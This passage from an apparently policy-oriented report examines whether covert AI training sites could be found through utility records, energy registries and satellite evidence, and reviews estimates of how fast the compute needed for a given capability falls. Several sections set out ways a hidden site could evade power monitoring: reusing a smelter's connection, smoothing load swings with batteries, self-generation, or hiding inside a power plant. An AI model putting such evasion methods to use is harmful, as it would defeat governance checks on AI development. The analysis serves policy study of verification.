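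Plans for a registry of large electricity users are still changing. In July 2026, the grid operator PJM proposed one covering 13 states (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, partly because the plan's rules for cutting off their power intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The idea of a registry seems to have survived, as 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report citing the legal site JD Supra, says that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry.

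The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, proposed a lower threshold in an April 2026 draft. NERC would register sites that connect at 60 kilovolts or more and have a total load of at least 20 MW, including at least 1 MW of computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). But the reliability standards NERC later sent to FERC start at 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, 商傳媒 reports.

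A 50 MW threshold would miss a lot of AI training. Under standard assumptions, a training run the size of GPT-5's draws 25 MW, so a site with half the threshold capacity could host it.

EIA has proposed a much lower threshold. On 27 November 2026, it announced plans for an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). A site able to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 100 days would be just large enough to be included. EIA expects 1,400 responses and would publish only totals. The notice leaves open whether operators would have to answer, although the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes an earlier letter in which EIA said it planned a mandatory survey. The pilot studies that began in March were voluntary. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in three regions and asked each about at least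 one of its data centers.

An operator could hide a site by leaving it out of its answers. Utility reports are harder to evade because the operator doesn't write them. 商傳媒 reports that on 1 December 2026 Congress passed a bill requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of utilities.

The European Union already has a lower reporting threshold. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but it exempts those that serve only defense or civil protection. A secret state project could easily fall under that exemption. In China, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of the country's electricity, so the government can probably obtain customer records whether or not operators have to report.

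| Size | Rule or proposal | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | FERC's definition of a large load | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20 MW | US Energy Department's 2025 proposal; NERC's draft registration test | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 MW of computing equipment | EIA's proposed survey | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.5 MW of computing equipment | EU reporting duty | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

### The load pattern

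According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an analyst would search utility records for a high, continuous load that barely changes between day and night. A common measure of this steadiness is the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand. An office complex that draws 10 MW for twelve hours and 3 MW for the other twelve averages 6.5 MW, so its load factor is 65%. A data center running one training job around the clock could come close to 100%, though its cooling equipment uses more power on hot afternoons.

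A utility can easily notice a flat 10 MW load, but the load doesn't show what the customer is doing, because many other kinds of customers have flat loads too. At around 10 MW, they include cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. At around 1 MW, they also include hotels, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, cold stores, and telephone exchanges.

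A developer could also take over a connection from a customer with a similar load. In Rockdale, Texas, two large cryptocurrency mines stand on the site of a former aluminium smelter. A data center in an old smelter or paper mill might need no new power line, and its meter readings could closely resemble the previous occupant's.

Legitimate data centers also make covert training harder to detect, and their number is growing. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026).

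### Why the number of similar customers sets the threshold

The detection threshold for utility records depends on how many ordinary customers an investigator would have to rule out, and smaller loads are far more common. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 MW and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, infer that the number above 1 MW is between 1,325 and 30,000.

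Newer US figures suggest that the lower ends of these ranges are out of date. EIA expects 1,400 responses from one country, already more than the low estimate of 1,325. Fortune reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 US data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 23 MW each. If most of them draw more than 10 MW, the United States alone may exceed the low worldwide estimate of 335 data centers of that size.

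Suppose a country has one hidden data center, and an analyst's test always flags it but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary customers with similar loads. The 1% is illustrative. The last column shows how long one team would need to inspect every flagged site at one a day.

| Similar customers | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | Time to inspect them all |
|---|---|---|---|
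| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 11 days |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 0.03% | 8 years |
| 3 million | 30,000 | 0.003% | 82 years |

Searching among 1,000 similar customers, roughly the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide, is manageable. Searching among 30,000 would take a sustained inspection program, and among millions it would be infeasible without a far more accurate test. Each time the number of similar customers grows tenfold, the test's false-positive rate must fall tenfold to keep the number of false alarms constant.

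Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States alone has millions of comparable customers at 100 kW. That is probably too high if it means customers with a flat load of that size. Average US demand is 450,000 MW, which equals the load of only 4.5 million such customers, and homes and factories use more than half of it. The true number is more likely in the hundreds of thousands, which would still produce thousands of false alarms.

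A government searching its own territory can shorten the list by removing customers it already knows are legitimate, and this is where registries and surveys would help most. If it could rule out 90% of 30,000 customers as genuine hospitals, cold stores and declared data centers, the 1% test would produce 30 false alarms instead of 300. But the government would have to verify each customer's identity, since a hidden data center could be registered as a cold store.

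Combining meter readings with satellite images could help too. If a second test also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary customers, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, both tests would wrongly flag only 3 of the 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two kinds of evidence as independent, but the tests' errors probably overlap, because a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine has both a flat load and a lot of cooling equipment. A 100 kW data center has no distinctive cooling equipment outside, so the images would add very little at that size.

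### Telling training from other uses

An investigator who has found a data center must still determine whether it is training a model. Training and serving users produce different patterns of power use. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that such pauses could change a data center's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. User requests arrive at different moments, so short fluctuations largely cancel out, but total demand may rise and fall with users' daily routines.

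An ordinary meter that records average use every 15 minutes would miss swings lasting seconds. Faster instruments are becoming more common because these swings can destabilise the grid. *Informational webinars on large computational load activities*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, describes sudden drops in demand and oscillations that developed within seconds. NERC responded with an alert telling grid companies to take specific actions, some of which concern fault recorders and other instruments for computing loads. The alert groups AI training with cryptocurrency mining and traditional data center work (NERC, 2026). Its purpose is to protect the grid, which doesn't require knowing what the chips are calculating.

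Operators can also smooth out the swings by installing batteries or capacitors that charge when the chips pause and discharge when they resume, or by having the chips perform useless calculations while they wait. Covering a 10 MW swing for five seconds takes only about 14 kilowatt-hours. An electric car's battery typically holds several times as much, although it couldn't deliver the energy that quickly. Grid operators have reason to welcome such equipment, so installing it wouldn't look suspicious.

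Smoothing removes rapid swings in load at the site's connection to the grid but leaves the average load unchanged. The resulting flat load could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine. A long interruption, such as a failed run that takes half an hour to restart, would be harder to hide. Bridging a 10 MW gap for that long would take 5,000 kilowatt-hours of storage, though the operator could give the chips other work instead. A site can also train models and serve users at the same time, which mixes the two load patterns.

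Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. They think it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record the pattern of power use that each type of work produces on those chips. That would require the state's cooperation, so the method is better suited to checking a declared site than to finding a secret one.

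### On-site generation

A developer can keep its load out of utility records by generating all its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. A site that uses 100 MW and generates only 90 MW of it may still appear to be a 10 MW customer if the utility records only the difference.

In the United States, it is becoming normal for large electricity users to generate their own power. In June 2026, FERC ordered grid operators to consider joint studies of new loads and the power plants built to serve them, and most of the operators must also write rules for loads that share a site with a power plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes a bill that would require data centers above a certain size to generate all the electricity they use. If many legitimate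 sites supplied themselves, a large computing site with a small grid connection would no longer stand out. Regulators do have some reason to look beyond a site's net draw from the grid, because PJM's new rules will restrict how far large sites can use their own generation to reduce transmission charges, with a threshold of 50 MW, according to Power Magazine.

Where generators have to report their output, evidence of self-supplied power shifts from utility records to power plant data. EIA's monthly and annual data cover nearly every American power plant. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, total generation rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in, and the plants consumed a growing share of their own output. An analyst could search for the same pattern at other plants, but EIA first learned of these miners from press articles and company reports.

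On-site generation also adds equipment and heat that satellites can detect, as the turbines at Colossus showed. Gas turbines need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries, and they give off heat of their own. If a turbine converts 40% of its fuel energy into electricity, a 10 MW data center needs 25 MW of fuel. The site then gives off about 25 MW of heat instead of 10 MW, and most of the extra 15 MW leaves through the turbine's hot exhaust.

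Solar power would avoid the exhaust but take up much more land. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, supplying a steady 10 MW would require 40 MW of panels and batteries for the night. At a typical two hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 80 hectares, about 400 times the area of the data center.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a data center would be better hidden inside an existing power plant. A 10 MW data center would use 1% of the output of a 1,000 MW plant, and the plant's cooling towers and waste heat would mask those of the data center. Such a site would evade a search of customers' meter readings and most searches from above.

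### Searches for cryptocurrency mines and cannabis farms

The closest precedent for this kind of search is the search for cryptocurrency mines. By early 2024, EIA had identified 137 mines in the United States. It had figures for the maximum power use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average. It had both the location and the capacity of only 52.

EIA compiled its list of mines from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, not from meter readings. The agency said miners were hard to identify among millions of electricity customers, partly because their sites vary widely in size and can move quickly to wherever power is cheapest. The Congressional Research Service warns that EIA's map is not a complete inventory.

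EIA estimated that Bitcoin mining in the United States used 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 2,900 to 10,400 MW. The gap between those figures equals the consumption of 750 data centers of 10 MW each, which shows how much a search can miss. EIA planned to narrow the gap with a mandatory monthly survey, but later discontinued the collection. A secret program would have been harder to find, because Bitcoin mining was legal and many mining companies published their capacity to attract investors.

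China's experience is closer to the case of a hidden site, because its government banned all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. Many miners left the country, but some reportedly continued illegally. China still accounted for 21% of Bitcoin mining in December 2021, according to Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. These figures don't show how hard officials searched or how many mines they found through electricity records, but they suggest that control of the grid isn't enough to eliminate unauthorised computing quickly.

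Police have also used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms, whose lamps and ventilation use far more power than a normal household. In Sacramento, California, the public utility for years gave police information on homes with high consumption, until a state court ended the practice in 2025. A cannabis farm in a house is easier to detect than a data center among businesses, because few homes use that much power. Even so, electric heating or a small cryptocurrency mine can raise a household's use in the same way. The court's decision also shows that a government may face legal limits on searching its own citizens' records.

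### Records in a rival state

All these searches had at least some access to domestic records or public information. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a suspected state could refuse. If the state owns the utility, the organisation holding the evidence answers to the government under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues propose obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices to measure activity on the grid, but an intelligence service would need enough coverage to find a site at an unknown location.

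An agreement could give inspectors access to utility records, though a cheating state could remove the hidden site from them. Inspectors could guard against this by metering substations themselves and comparing the electricity supplied to an area with its customers' recorded use. Some of the difference would always come from losses in the wires. If a substation supplied 100 MW and inspectors could predict those losses to within 2 MW, an unrecorded 10 MW customer would be obvious, but a 1 MW customer could pass as an error in the estimate.

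## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

The detection thresholds for satellites and utility records change slowly, while better algorithms and data keep raising the capability a developer can get from each megawatt. Researchers have estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls by comparing models released at different times. Their main estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

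### A curve that shifts left

When training methods stay the same, models trained with more compute are more capable. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. If one model reaches a certain level with 10^25 FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10^24 FLOP, progress over that year was 10×.

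A developer can also use the better method to build a more capable model with the same compute. Researchers call this growth in "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. After a year of 10× progress, a developer who still uses 10^25 FLOP has as much effective compute as 10^26 FLOP provided with the old method.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Developers now filter web pages heavily and add text written by other models. Ho notes that if efficiency improved 10× a year, the methods used for DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those used for GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that changes in model design alone could explain so large a gain.

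Treating efficiency gains as a shifting line also assumes that the line's slope stays constant. In experiments that add or remove innovations one at a time, some seem to make the line steeper, so large runs gain more than small ones. If so, a single yearly factor is only an average over the run sizes in the data.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Researchers can observe it fairly directly, since they only need each model's release date, test scores and training compute.

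Progress at the frontier is how much newer methods improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on what the old methods would have achieved at today's scale, and nobody has trained a model that large with them. Researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

Followers can catch up faster because they know that the capability is achievable, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. But compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, in which case a better method would save more compute there.

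For detection, catch-up progress matters more than frontier progress, because it determines how soon someone at a 5 MW site could reproduce a capability that first appeared at a 100 MW site. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, catch-up progress would force governments to keep lowering their compute thresholds, and developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, controls based on compute would probably be infeasible.

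### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and used the roughly 231 that had enough information. The models were scored on their error, called loss, in predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

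They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Algorithmic progress is represented by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time, so a parameter or token in 2023 counts for more than one in 2012. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the two effective values.

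They tested about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out models and predicting their scores. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still bases its figure of 2× to 6× on this study. A later calculation with updated data, which Ho lists in the February 2026 essay, left the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

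Some of this uncertainty arises because methods improved while training runs grew, making it hard to tell how much each contributed. Progress was also uneven. The transformer, the 2017 model design that nearly all large language models now use, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of 22,000×, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000× in their data.

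The estimate probably understates catch-up progress in newer models. It covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also describes the average trend in methods, while a secret developer would presumably copy the most efficient ones available.

### A common scale for capability

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to follow a fixed capability for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

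They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from model families that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 provided enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

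The result depends heavily on those three families, which together contain 12 models. The estimate is 4× a year using only the Llama 2 family and 20× using only Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to add less capability in the Llama 3.1 family, so under the formula, better methods account for more of the industry's improvement. Including their error ranges, the estimates across the families run from 1× to 50×.

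Other choices gave different estimates from the same data. Including models trained on the outputs of stronger ones gave 5× a year. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave 20×, with a 95% confidence interval of 7× to 40×. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues measured catch-up progress directly by finding later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median was 10× a year, but results ranged from 2× to 400× across capability levels, and they considered this method less reliable than their main one.

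### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote its draft treaty, applied the direct method to more data. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

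Scher chose a score, such as 20, and listed the models that had reached it by release date. He kept only the first model and those that used less compute than every earlier one. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute against release date. The slope of that line is the rate of catch-up progress at that score.

The line for a score of 20 starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and seven more models set new lows for compute by July 2025. The line falls by 0.934 powers of ten a year, so the required compute fell 8.6× a year (10^0.934 ≈ 8.6), or about 150× over 28 months. That takes it from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. On standard terms, the power needed drops from 8 MW to about 50 kW.

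Scher repeated this for scores from 5 to 60. The table shows seven of the twelve lines, with the weight he gave each in the average.

| Score on the index | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
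| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median of all twelve lines is 16× a year. The weighted mean, calculated from the slopes, is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. After also considering other studies, he estimated catch-up progress at about 20× a year, with an 80% confidence interval of 2× to 200×.

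As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it using about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 times less, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 47× a year. On standard terms, the power needed fell from 3.3 MW to 0.3 MW. But the newer model generated about seven times as much text to complete the tests, so it replaced some training compute with compute spent on answering.

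### Weaknesses of the lines

Many of the lines rest on very few models. The line for a score of 60 has only two, released 55 days apart. The earlier one appears to have been OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The later one, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used about 1.3 times less compute. Repeating that improvement every 55 days would give a 5.7× reduction per year (1.3^(365/55)), but Scher gave this line no weight.

A trend line based on only a few models can change greatly when one is removed. The line for a score of 10 is based on three models, and removing one gives a yearly fall in required compute of between 1.15× and 10 million×, depending on which model is removed. The line for a score of 20 is based on eight models and is much steadier, with a yearly fall of between 8× and 33×.

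The line for a score of 45 gives a yearly rate of 30,000×, which can't be realistic, and including it raises the weighted mean from 25× to 57×. A single extreme line barely changes the median, so Scher's median of 16× is more dependable than the mean.

Errors in the compute estimates tend to make the lines steeper. The method always selects the model trained with the least compute, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is especially likely to end up on a line. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, had wrong compute figures. Even a "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3. If a line consisted of two models released seven months apart, underestimating the second model's compute by that much would inflate the yearly rate more than sixfold.

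Many closed models are missing because their training compute isn't public, which could bias the result either way. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at the level of xAI's Grok 3 and may well have used less compute. Including it would have made the line for that level less steep. But efficient closed models are also missing from the later end of the lines, and including those would make them steeper.

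Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, so a small new model could match an older one's score without being as useful in practice. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the study's average k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of about 2 in training compute. Tuning on that scale would matter over a few months, but it couldn't explain a fall of 16× every year. The Intelligence Index also includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models score lower than they might have if they had been trained on such tasks.

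The data mostly leave out post-training compute. Scher believes it added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, though Grok 4 used a lot. This omission makes models that gain much of their ability in post-training look more efficient than they are.

### The Grok 3 objection

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised a more specific objection in a public discussion of Scher's analysis. Shah argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the result. Their developers were widely believed to have made up for weaker methods with enormous amounts of compute. If so, an efficient developer could beat those models with far less compute, without any new discovery.

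Grok 3 illustrates the problem. It was the first point on the trend line for a score of 45, in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. Scher agreed that nobody had improved training methods tenfold in that week.

Scher then repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. Without Grok 3, the line for a score of 45 still fell by more than 3,000× a year. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, though he noted that removing two models had changed the mean considerably. He still thought that Scher's method overestimated catch-up progress, because developers tune models to benchmarks and newer models use more compute when answering. But he agreed that 3× a year was too low.

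Shah also suggested measuring separately how fast followers catch up with inefficient leaders, such as Grok and Llama, and with efficient ones, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. This matters for detection because an inefficient leader's site may use far more power than the capability requires, and a more efficient developer could reproduce the capability at a much smaller site almost immediately. An inspector can't tell from outside the first site how efficient its owner's methods are.

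### Estimates from 2026

After reviewing these studies in the February 2026 essay, Ho gave a personal estimate of about 10× a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate doesn't separate catch-up from frontier progress. The error ranges of the pre-training estimates Ho compared together ran from about 1.1× to 300×. One of the studies, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, gave 3×, with a range of 2× to 40×. Whitfill had also criticised one of Ho's earlier papers for treating all developers as equally efficient at any given time. Correcting for that could make the growth rate higher, or as much as nine times lower.

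Ho still found it convincing that such different methods all pointed to a fall of several times a year. A single comparison supports the lower end of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a 2020 model, but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho's essay estimates progress between the two at 2× to 5× a year, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. Epoch AI's page on the subject, *AI software progress*, listed no newer overall estimate in November 2026.

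Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and found that the rate depends heavily on which models they tracked. Progress shared by the whole industry reduced the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods they compared. The least compute any major developer used to train a model that scored 15% fell faster, by 50× in total, or about 7× a year. Including small developers raised the total fall to nearly 8,000×, or roughly 90× a year.

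The least compute needed to reach a given capability falls faster than the average, partly because efficiency varies so much between models. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models by the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. As more developers release models, the most efficient one is likely to be further ahead of the average. A secret project would follow the faster trend only if it could match the most efficient models. An ordinary team would need more compute and therefore a larger site.

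Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide some evidence for slower progress. Using six benchmarks and about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated a boundary near the top of the range of scores for each amount of pre-training compute. They fitted the boundary to earlier models and checked how well it described later ones. On four of the six tasks, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2% of what they expected, but in mathematical reasoning the boundary kept rising.

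If the required compute had been falling tenfold a year on those four tasks, many later models would probably have scored above the old boundary. The results may be easier to reconcile where models were already close to a benchmark's maximum, since a large gain in efficiency can then add only a few points. The contrast with mathematics also suggests that catch-up progress varies by capability. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference, with shared progress of 11× on a mathematics benchmark and 7.5× on MMLU-Pro over the same period. No public study measures the rate for the capabilities that worry governments most, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

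Prices give a separate indication of progress. The cost of using a model of a given capability has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Some of that fall reflects cheaper chips, competition, and developers spending more on training to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that, with the effect of hardware removed, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.2× a year for open models (90% confidence interval 1.5× to 6.8×).

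That is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training, and to a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares similar figures and gives halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one figure describes the compute used in pre-training, another describes the price of running finished models, and Amodei didn't derive his guess from a published dataset.

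### The forecast for September 2026

Scher and Shah also turned their disagreement into checkable forecasts. They started with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each predicted the least training compute that anyone would have used to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% range | Fall in one year |
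|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |

On standard terms, the central forecasts correspond to runs of about 110 kW and 70 kW, compared with 1.4 MW for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Shah added that catch-up progress was probably slower than his forecast implied, because benchmark scores tend to exaggerate it.

The date has passed, but the outcome remains unclear because Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, a small Alibaba model, scored 43.5 in April 2026, the month it was released (Design for Online, *Qwen*, 2026). Its score fell to 32 on version 4.1.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*) and to 19 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*). By early November, Raschka (2026) was using version 5.0.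 A score of 65 from 2025 can't be compared directly with any of these.

Qwen3.6 35B A3B is nonetheless a plausible candidate for the model that reached the old level with the least compute. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for the successor to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2*. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, Shah's 3 × 10^23 FLOP would train it on about 17 trillion tokens. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a similar number of active parameters, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Alibaba used that much again, and if the new model would have scored 65 on the old index, the required compute fell about fivefold in a year. That would be slower than either central forecast but within both ranges. Another model may have reached the same level with less compute. Settling the forecast would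 require scores on the 2025 version of the index and reliable compute figures for the best small models.

### Which rate applies to detection

A rate of 3× a year is probably too low for catch-up progress, because it comes from average trends in pre-training, and even Scher's critic rejected it. The 60× figure depends too much on one implausible line. Ho's 10× and Scher's median of 16× are more reasonable central values, although a true rate of 3× or 50× wouldn't contradict the evidence. The table converts each yearly factor into a halving time using 12 months × ln 2 / ln(factor).

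| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year (range) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Average progress in pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Progress among the most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Catch-up progress | 10× (2× to 400×) | 3.6 months |
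| Scher, median | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 16× | 3.0 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 57× | 2.1 months |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up progress, including the following year | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.8 months |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgement covering all training compute | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Average progress across developers, 2023 to 2024 | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
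| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest model | Catch-up progress at a low score, major developers | 7× | 4.3 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 7.1 months |

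## Why the gains may be smaller for small training runs

If better methods help large runs more than small ones, the energy needed to train a model to a given capability falls quickly while training still requires a large site, then more slowly as it approaches the detection thresholds.

Suppose developers find three improvements that would each cut the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run tenfold. If they work equally well at every size, the power needed falls from 38 MW to 4 MW, then to 0.4 MW and 0.04 MW. If each gain instead grows with the 0.4 power of compute, a run ten times smaller gains 2.5 times less. The first improvement still reduces the power to 4 MW, but the second then cuts compute only 4×, to reach 1 MW, and the third 2.3×, to reach 0.4 MW. That is ten times the power needed when the improvements work equally well at every size.

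### Taking a modern model apart

The 0.4 power comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

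| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how each unit responds to its input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | After each step to before it | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Older schedules to cosine decay | Under 1.05× |
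| Optimizer | Turns errors into adjustments of the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.7× to 1.9× |

These gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, keeping an Adam-type optimizer, the model needed only 1.33× as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains predicts about 3.4×. They compare reversing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

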